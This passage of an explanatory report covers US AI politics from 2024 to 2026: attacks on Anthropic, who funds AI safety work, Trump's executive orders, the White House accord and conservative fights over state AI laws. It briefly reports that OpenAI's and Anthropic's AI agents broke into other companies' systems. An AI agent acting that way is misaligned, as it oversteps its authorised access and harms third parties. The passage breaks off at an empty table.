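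Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to much more. In a July 2024 letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he complained that the order encouraged "rigorous regulation" and imposed invasive reporting requirements. The quoted phrase is from the order's paragraph on civil rights, and the reporting requirements are in section 4.2. Cruz also called "algorithmic discrimination" an "alarmist phrase" that officials could use to justify censorship, and so treated the civil-rights and safety policies as parts of one scheme. Later that year he wrote to the Justice Department to ask about foreign influence on American AI policy. He pointed to the administration's agreement with Britain on evaluating AI models and to a treaty with the European Union and other countries (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign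 Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, 2024).

By the Republican convention in July 2024, the party had dropped the legal argument. Its platform promised to repeal the order, saying the order hinders innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology", Fortune (2024) reported. The platform did not mention that the order dealt with biological weapons.

### Sacks, Anthropic and the wider accusation

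After Trump returned to office and revoked the order, the argument shifted to the people who had supported similar policies. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that on October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its regulator. Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening governments into passing rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups cannot.

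He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, extended the charge to the whole AI safety lobby, arguing that it had traditionally been allied with the left and was angry about its lost influence, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to distance himself from the partisan argument by endorsing Vice President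 JD Vance's view that policy should maximize helpful uses of AI and minimize harmful ones.

Anthropic's critics could point to its policy positions. According to Nolan, it was the only major AI developer to back California's SB 53, and it had repeatedly opposed federal efforts to block state AI laws. Amodei had also compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". Sacks denied targeting the company and noted that the White House had approved its Claude app for government use.

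MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reported that Sacks criticized Anthropic in March 2026 for hiring Biden's AI officials. He referred to a 2024 interview in which the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that under Biden's policy AI start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist". The executive order contains no such policy and includes a promise to support small developers. But Andreessen was describing warnings he said his team had received, and the order's text can't show whether they received them.

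Later that month Sacks, who had left the AI czar's job, made a more careful version of the argument. He objected that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need federal permission before releasing models or selling chips abroad. He also allowed that Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). That concession weakens the claim that Anthropic was pursuing a cynical business strategy, though Sacks maintained that the rules would protect big companies whatever the motive. A permission system would also go well beyond Biden's order, which only required reports.

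The accusation combines three claims: that Democrats fund the work, that Democrats vote for the policies, and that the danger is exaggerated. A person could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

### Who funds the work

The claim about money is largely true. The movement's biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation gave about $400 million to AI safety work in 2025, while Longview Philanthropy, another large funder, gave $60 million. Moskovitz gave $38 million to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris in 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*.

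Moskovitz is a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its members share his politics, and many have gone into AI safety. In a 2022 survey of 3,567 effective altruists, 76.6% leaned left and 2.9% leaned right. Not all of them work on AI, but the gap is so large that those who do probably lean left too.

The Examiner's headline figure of $174 million is less informative because it combines donations by Anthropic's chief executive, board members and investors over several elections. Amodei gave about $214,000, or about 0.12 percent of the total. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, had given more than $20 million before he joined Anthropic's board in May 2025. The total also includes donations by investors such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who gave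 $5.6 million to Biden's 2020 campaign. Rich technology investors gave to Democrats for many reasons, and the Examiner does not show that AI policy was one of them. It also reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave $200,000 to Biden's 2024 campaign, which is close to Amodei's total.

Employees' donations are better evidence, because they are recent and many concern AI directly. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 campaign donations worth more than $880,000 in total, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. (Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving.) About a third of the money went to two Democrats, Alex Bores of New York and Scott Wiener of California, who had each written state AI safety legislation.

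OpenAI's staff also gave to Bores and Wiener, though less. But the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $50 million to a pro-Trump super PAC and to a network that spent heavily against Bores, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that examined federal records from January 2025 to June 2026.

People who work on frontier models and want them regulated often support Democrats, but not necessarily out of party loyalty. Bores was running in a Democratic primary, where a donation helps one Democrat against another. His donors may have cared more about his AI law than about his party.

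### Former officials and outside staff

Anthropic has hired prominent members of the Biden administration. Tarun Chhabra, formerly of the National Security Council, leads its national security policy. Elizabeth Kelly, who was a White House economic aide and then ran the AI Safety Institute, also joined.

But other AI companies have also hired former Biden officials. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. The project is a progressive watchdog that wants to keep these people out of the next Democratic administration, so it has no reason to favor OpenAI or Anthropic. Its figures are raw counts, and Anthropic's might look larger as a share of its staff. Still, anyone who takes these hires as proof that Anthropic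 is a Democratic company would have to say the same of OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Former senior Biden officials hired (Revolving Door Project) | 14 | 22 |
| Employees' donations to campaigns, to March 2026 (Transformer) | More than $880,000 | More than $300,000 |
| Employees' donations to Bores, to June 2026 (Mission Local) | $254,000 | $86,000 |
| Employees' donations to Wiener, to June 2026 (Mission Local) | About $200,000 | $93,000 |

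Anthropic has also courted Republicans. The Revolving Door Project notes that the company hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with links to Trump, and gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association in May 2026. Companies under political attack often do this, so these moves are weak evidence of what their leaders believe.

Cruz also claimed that outside interests were paying people to write AI policy inside the government. In 2024 he wrote to four agencies about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets universities and nonprofits lend employees to the government. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, he wondered how agencies had met the order's deadlines after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. He cited press reports that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council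 and the Defense and Commerce departments, and concluded that "large AI technology companies" were steering policy. That doesn't follow, since the reported funding came from a foundation rather than an AI company, although Moskovitz did own part of Anthropic.

The best-documented case partly supports Cruz. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a White House adviser, used the law to bring in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research center that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy, almost the center's only funder, had given it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. But the documents also show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month. Buchanan said that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law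 to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledges that such ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's opinions.

In other cases, foundation money did pay the salaries. The Horizon Institute, a nonprofit with Open Philanthropy funding, placed fellows in federal departments and in Congress, including on Cruz's committee. A critic in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* calls this a conflict of interest. Horizon replies that it does not pursue particular policies or screen fellows for ideology.

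RAND, a large research institute, is a more direct link between the movement's money and Biden's order. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that senior RAND staff had extensive input into the order, and that RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reports that in September 2024 Cruz asked Matheny, by then RAND's president, to explain RAND's role in the drafting. So the movement did have influence in the Biden administration. On most issues, other donors also fund experts who advise governments, and whether the movement's influence was improper depends partly on whether one objects to that too.

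### Who supports the policies

In December 2025, Michigan Public (2025) described Democratic politicians as broadly supportive of AI regulation and Republicans as divided. But many Republicans do support it, and some acted before Biden did. In June 2022, the Republican senator Rob Portman and the Democrat Gary Peters introduced a bill on global catastrophic risks that covered AI. In September 2023, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to get a license, which was stricter than anything in Biden's order. Steve Bannon signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

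Republicans have also sponsored rules that other Republicans consider left-wing. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, Cruz attacked a "woke AI nonprofit" for helping create a Texas bill that resembled European regulation. A Republican legislator, Giovanni Capriglione, introduced that bill.

Some safety groups have conservative leaders. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First Action with the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The group has run ads for two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts, The Spokesman-Review reported. These ads are limited evidence of conservative support, because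 $20 million of the group's money came from Anthropic and the ads were about children's online safety and chip exports to China, which appeal to Republicans who may have no view on catastrophic AI risk.

Leading Democrats have opposed some of the AI safety movement's main proposals. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill SB 1047 after Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, opposed it. Elon Musk, who was supporting Trump, wanted the bill to pass. Newsom later vetoed AB 1064, which would have restricted children's access to chatbots. The Revolving Door Project attributes that veto to opposition from the AI industry.

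### Whether the worry is correct

Even if every researcher who fears AI-designed pathogens voted for Democrats, someone would still have to test a model to find out whether it can help an amateur make a pathogen. Likewise, Brockman's donations to a pro-Trump group are no evidence that OpenAI's models are safe.

Funding can still affect what people believe about AI risk. A foundation worried about catastrophe will probably fund more research on how it might happen than on why it might not, and someone who reads only that research could become too alarmed. A company that sells AI has an incentive to understate the risks when it tests its own products, and Sacks would add that a company seeking regulation has a reason to exaggerate them. These are good reasons for people with different loyalties to repeat the important tests.

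Trump's administration has started doing some of this testing itself. Under an executive order from June 2026, developers can voluntarily submit new frontier models to the government, and the National Security Agency uses a classified process to assess what the models can do.

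## Why did federal policy turn to faster AI development after 2024?

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 gave the tech right a large say in federal AI policy, and for about a year it got most of what it wanted. Its influence weakened in 2026, when a new model turned out to be dangerously good at hacking and some of the president's own advisers began asking for safeguards. By December 2026, the administration was setting deadlines for six AI companies to keep safety promises, with no penalty for breaking them.

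### The move to Trump

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, and both had long supported Democrats. In July 2024 they published an essay, *The Little Tech Agenda*, about the government's treatment of start-ups, and then endorsed Trump on their podcast.

They had several complaints about the Biden administration. Its antitrust officials were challenging takeovers by large technology companies, and selling to a large company is one of the main ways that start-up investors get their money back. Its financial regulators were suing cryptocurrency firms, an industry in which Andreessen and Horowitz had invested billions. Biden had also proposed a minimum tax of 25% on people worth more than $100 million, counting gains on shares they had not yet sold. Andreessen described this as the final straw, because a founder can be rich on paper and have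 little cash. (The proposal would have let many such people defer the tax for a charge, so it was less drastic than he made it sound.)

They also feared that regulators would do to AI what they had done to crypto. Andreessen had written in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because slower progress would delay new medicines. Horowitz said on the podcast that "the future of America is literally at stake". Three months later, he told his staff that he would also donate to Kamala Harris's side.

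Elon Musk switched to the Republicans for reasons other than opposition to AI rules. He announced in 2022 that he would vote Republican because Democrats had become "the party of division & hate", and he often complained about the agencies that regulate his companies. But he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, and he backed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, a month after endorsing Trump.

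### How many people moved

The shift was very large in dollars but small in the number of people. Musk alone spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump. But Reuters reported in September 2024 that employees of Google's parent company and their families had given Harris's campaign about $2.2 million, almost 40 times as much as they gave Trump's. Federal law caps what each person can give directly to a campaign but not what they can give to a super PAC, so those figures are a better guide to how many people supported each side than super PAC donations are. Many wealthy investors also stayed with the Democrats, and hundreds of venture capitalists signed a pledge to support Harris.

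The founders who switched parties may not have changed their views much. A survey of more than 600 technology entrepreneurs and executives, published in 2019 by the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the technology journalist Gregory Ferenstein, found that most were liberal on taxes and social issues but closer to Republicans on regulation. That gave some of them a reason to switch when the Biden administration made regulation more important to their businesses.

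The split between leaders and staff continued after the election. Several of the largest donors to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, in 2025 were AI executives or investors, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave it $25 million that year, while some OpenAI employees backed Democrats who wanted to regulate the company.

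### A year of getting its way

In December 2024, Trump chose David Sacks, an investor who had hosted a fundraiser for him that June, as his adviser on AI and crypto. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, joined as a policy adviser.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It made "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy and required agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with that goal. It also gave Sacks and two other officials 180 days to write an action plan.

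At a summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, the rules may be meant to benefit the company. Sacks made the same charge against Anthropic eight months later. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

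In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had always been voluntary. The center kept testing models for some of the same dangers, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

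The action plan, *Winning the Race*, followed on July 23. It aimed to speed up private innovation, build infrastructure such as data centers, and strengthen American leadership in AI policy and security, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The same day, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in government. That December, he signed Executive Order 14365, which targets state AI laws.

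But the plan kept more of the safety agenda than its title suggests. It acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier models are poorly understood, and proposed funding research on how to interpret and control them. It called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks. It also proposed that institutions with federal research funding should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, to make it harder to build a pathogen.

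The plan preserved much less of the civil-rights half of Biden's policy. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. People worried about discrimination therefore lost nearly all of Biden's measures against it, while those worried about catastrophe lost mandatory reporting but kept some research and testing.

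The administration also opposed international rules. At a summit in India in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

### The order that Trump shelved, then signed

Sacks left his White House job in late March 2026. Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company shared it only with the government and a small group of companies that run important software, so that they could fix their weaknesses before attackers found them. This made one kind of catastrophic AI risk an immediate problem for the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who led much of the government's response. By May, Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were reportedly pushing for guardrails, according to the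 Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026).

Trump's advisers disagreed about how to oversee AI. Kevin Hassett, his top economic adviser, suggested licensing models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and Wiles rebuked him on social media. Officials settled on a voluntary system in which companies could give security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI indicated their support.

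Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, but the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Musk, Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that only "doomers" wanted the order. Sacks feared that companies would end up needing government approval in practice, and that a later president could make the system compulsory.

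Because the draft already ruled out compulsory licensing, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks's side was objecting to the government having "any settled role at all". They accepted that a 90-day wait would hurt a company in a fast-moving race, and that officials who help choose which companies get early access could favor some. But they thought the alternative was worse, because the government would still intervene, case by case and without rules. It had just done so on April 30, when the administration blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

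On June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a nearly identical order without a public event. The main change was to cut the 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This first limited release may come well before the public gets the model.

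| | Biden's order (2023) | Trump's order (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's role | Must report to the government | May offer access to the government |
| Models covered | Set by the computing power used in training, until officials chose another definition | Set by hacking ability in classified tests |
| Main dangers | Cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, evading human control | Cyberattacks |
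| Power to block a release | None | None |

Trump's order is better designed in one respect, because a test measures a dangerous ability directly, while computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But the order covers only one kind of danger, and a company can ignore it.

Critics on the left and right disliked the executive order for opposite reasons. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes Bernie Sanders as saying it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who doubted that it would be voluntary in practice. But critics on both sides could agree that the details should be public, and 28 groups asked Trump on September 9 to publish the confidential framework his officials had drawn up under the order. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter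 re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) included the liberal Center for American Progress, the conservative Americans for Prosperity, and R Street. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could lead to regulatory capture, which Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking.

### September 2026: the companies ask to slow down

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported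 that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a voluntary slowdown and that more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the government. Leaders at Google and Musk's SpaceXAI also called for a slower pace.

Trump rejected the idea the next day, on a visit to Ireland. He blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" and added, "Whoever wins AI wins." Sacks told the companies to slow themselves down if they were so worried, and the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, agreed that they did not need Congress for that. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes a wider suspicion of regulatory capture among Trump's allies in venture capital.

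Sacks's answer is a fair test of sincerity, since a company that believes its next model is dangerous can delay it. But it does not address the companies' main difficulty. If Anthropic stops for six months and its competitors don't, the dangerous models still arrive, and Anthropic loses customers and influence. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage. It might also protect the companies already in the lead, so the proposal could make sense as both a safety measure and a business strategy.

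The public's views were closer to Amodei's than to Trump's. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump invited the companies' leaders to lunch, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Trump now calls AI in general "super intelligence", and that day he ordered federal agencies to do the same. This is confusing because researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people.

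The accord has four layers of checks, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes in detail. It originally had no deadlines. Officials and the companies agreed to some on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What the company promised in September | Deadline agreed in December |
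|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
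| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. The accord leaves open whether the measures will become law, but it creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". A company that misses a deadline would risk embarrassment and the president's anger, which may matter to firms that need federal contracts and permits. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed in public to follow the accord might face some legal risk.

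The accord resembles the voluntary promises that Biden obtained in July 2023, partly from the same companies. Trump's version adds auditors and board committees but omits promises on bias and privacy. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei had asked for a slowdown, but none of the four layers requires one.

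On October 4, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vance, Bessent and Scott Kupor are members. Kupor, the government's personnel director, is a former managing partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, so the tech right is still represented in the group, although an intelligence official now leads it.

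### Donors, ideology or China?

Rich donors seem to have gained access to Trump, and with it some influence over the details and timing of the policy, but they probably did not set its direction. Many of Trump's critics think that donors bought the policy, and their best evidence is the cancelled ceremony in May, when a few phone calls from very rich men undid weeks of work by several departments. But Republicans in Congress were attacking Biden's order in 2023, and the party had promised to repeal it before Musk and Andreessen endorsed Trump. The Brockmans' $25 million came later still. The donors also disagreed with one another: OpenAI favored the order that Musk and Zuckerberg opposed, and Trump signed it anyway within two weeks.

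Ideology better explains the direction of policy. Trump disliked regulation before he had any technology donors, and Sacks believes that almost any federal rule will slow American companies down. But Trump let his officials decide which companies could use Mythos, so he did not simply want the government to stay out. His administration has objected more to permanent rules than to the use of government power.

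Trump usually cites competition with China as the reason for faster AI development. In May he said he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, and in September he again described AI as a race. The law firm Jones Walker points out that this argument assumes safety rules make a country less competitive. Biden's officials also worried about China, but they concluded that the government needed to know more about frontier models. Trump has also allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to Chinese customers, which suggests that rivalry with China does not outrank everything else. The concern about China is probably sincere, but it supports fast development only for someone who already thinks that rules do more harm than good.

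None of these explanations accounts well for the June order. Trump's donors were divided, he still disliked regulation, and China was still a rival. The main change since 2025 was that an American company had built a model that could help hackers attack critical infrastructure, and Trump's officials had to decide who could use it.

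## Why do populist and religious conservatives oppose the AI industry?

Populist and religious conservatives distrust the companies that build AI and fear what the technology will do to children, workers and the standing of human beings. Since 2025 they and Democrats have kept Congress from overriding state AI laws. These conservatives have been much less successful at getting the federal rules that some of them want.

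### Their complaints

The oldest complaint is about social media. Many conservatives believe that the big platforms silenced them, most famously when Twitter and Facebook suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021, and they expect AI companies to do the same. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has written an AI bill that promises to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities" (Mitchell, 2026, *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*). Someone can hold this grievance without thinking AI is dangerous in any other way.

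Harm to children is probably the objection with the widest appeal. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counselor, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that "we don't beta-test on our kids". In September 2025 Matthew Raine told US senators that a chatbot had encouraged his 16-year-old son, Adam, to kill himself and had offered to write the note. The family is suing OpenAI. Other families have sued Character.AI, a chatbot company that Marc Andreessen's firm backed, so some conservatives hold the tech right partly responsible.

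Josh Hawley's main concern is AI's effect on workers. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, quote his charge that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". The word "worth" matters because a government check could replace a laid-off driver's wages but not his sense of being useful. Steve Bannon worries more about young people, telling Mitchell that people enter a profession in their twenties and that AI is blocking entry to administrative, managerial and junior technology jobs.

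Bannon also fears that a few owners of technology will hold too much power, a concern that safer models would not address. He uses "technofeudalism" to mean a society in which these owners have the kind of power over everyone else that lords had over serfs. He calls them "Broligarchs" and says the White House technology office is "basically captive" to them.

Religious critics object to humans building their own rival or successor. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that they believe God made people in his image and gave them a special place, which nothing else should take. Joe Allen, a writer who appears on Bannon's podcast, calls the project "among the most blasphemous endeavors" because its aim is "a de facto God". The AI safety movement mostly worries that developers will fail to control a machine smarter than people, but in Allen's view building one would be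 wrong even if they could control it.

### Churches and the pope

Religious leaders have asked for different things. In May 2025, a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House urging caution, but said they wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly" rather than slow down. One of them, Jeff Grenell, teaches trainee pastors to let AI write an outline but not a manuscript.

In March 2026 the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. A labor federation's technology institute and the Progressive Democrats of America also endorsed it. In May about three dozen church leaders signed a letter asking Trump to require AI companies to get government approval for their most powerful models.

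Pope Leo XIV has given conservative campaigners, Catholic or not, a message that appeals well beyond his church. He has called on the people who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". When the Institute for Family Studies showed voters that statement without his name, 60% agreed with it, more than agreed with any of the four other statements tested. The institute reasonably treats this as a sign that voters want caution, but the statement is addressed to engineers and does not mention laws, so an opponent of regulation could also agree with it.

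Michael Toscano, who runs the institute's technology program, wants religious Americans to have a formal role. He has proposed a council that would bring their representatives together with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser.

### The fight over state AI laws

The main test of the camp's strength has been preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill". Few people noticed, and the House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

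Senate rules let a budget bill pass with a simple majority, but they exclude measures that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, who by then chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal funding. His June 5 version linked it to $500 million in new broadband grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. States that wanted a share would have to refrain from regulating AI for ten years.

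Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the measure was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that Kratsios and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, supported it. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The governors' letter praised Trump's vision of "American AI dominance" but refused to give up their states' powers to protect citizens. Paxton's concern was more practical, because Texas had just passed a law protecting children from AI and its legislature would not meet again for two years. Cruz's solution had also made some Republican senators fear for the broadband grants, according to Axios (2025).

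On the last weekend of June, Blackburn agreed with Cruz to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. Cruz said that Trump supported the deal and that it protected children and artists. Bannon and others complained angrily to Blackburn's office, and late on Monday she backed out. She said the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed deleting the moratorium, and early on July 1 the Senate agreed, 99 to 1.

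The 99-1 vote against the moratorium greatly overstates the opposition. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that by about one in the morning everyone had realized the moratorium would lose. Senators who liked it had nothing to gain by voting for it, and would have had to defend that vote at home. Cruz voted to delete his own provision and admitted that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. The one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed Trump's bill as a whole, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

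Deleting the moratorium took 51 votes. If all 47 senators in the Democratic caucus opposed it, they needed only four Republicans, and five had broken with Cruz: Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson and Susan Collins. The episode is therefore good evidence that about 52 senators opposed the moratorium. The other 47 who voted to delete it may have agreed with them or simply gone along with the majority.

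The opponents did not agree on what should come next, either. Neither Blackburn nor Cantwell was defending state AI laws permanently. Blackburn objected to blocking the states before Congress had passed its own protections for children and privacy, and her AI bill would create one federal rulebook. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Cantwell as hoping for "a new federal framework".

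Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 through the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes and members find hard to vote against. They gave up in early December for lack of support.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband money left over after they pay to build their networks, and it directed Sacks and Kratsios to draft a proposal for a federal law.

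Conservative pressure seems to have softened the order. The White House revised it after a backlash from Trump's base, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, which relays a Washington Post report. The final text told the two advisers not to propose overriding state child-safety laws. Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, still criticized the order.

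An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, pointed out within days. The task force still has to persuade judges, and it had not won a court ruling against a state AI law by the end of November 2026, judging by Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But lawsuits can have an effect before anyone wins them. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026 after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over it, though the state's politicians also had their own doubts about the original.

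In Congress and the federal agencies, the proposals of 2026 differed mainly in how much state law they would leave standing.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
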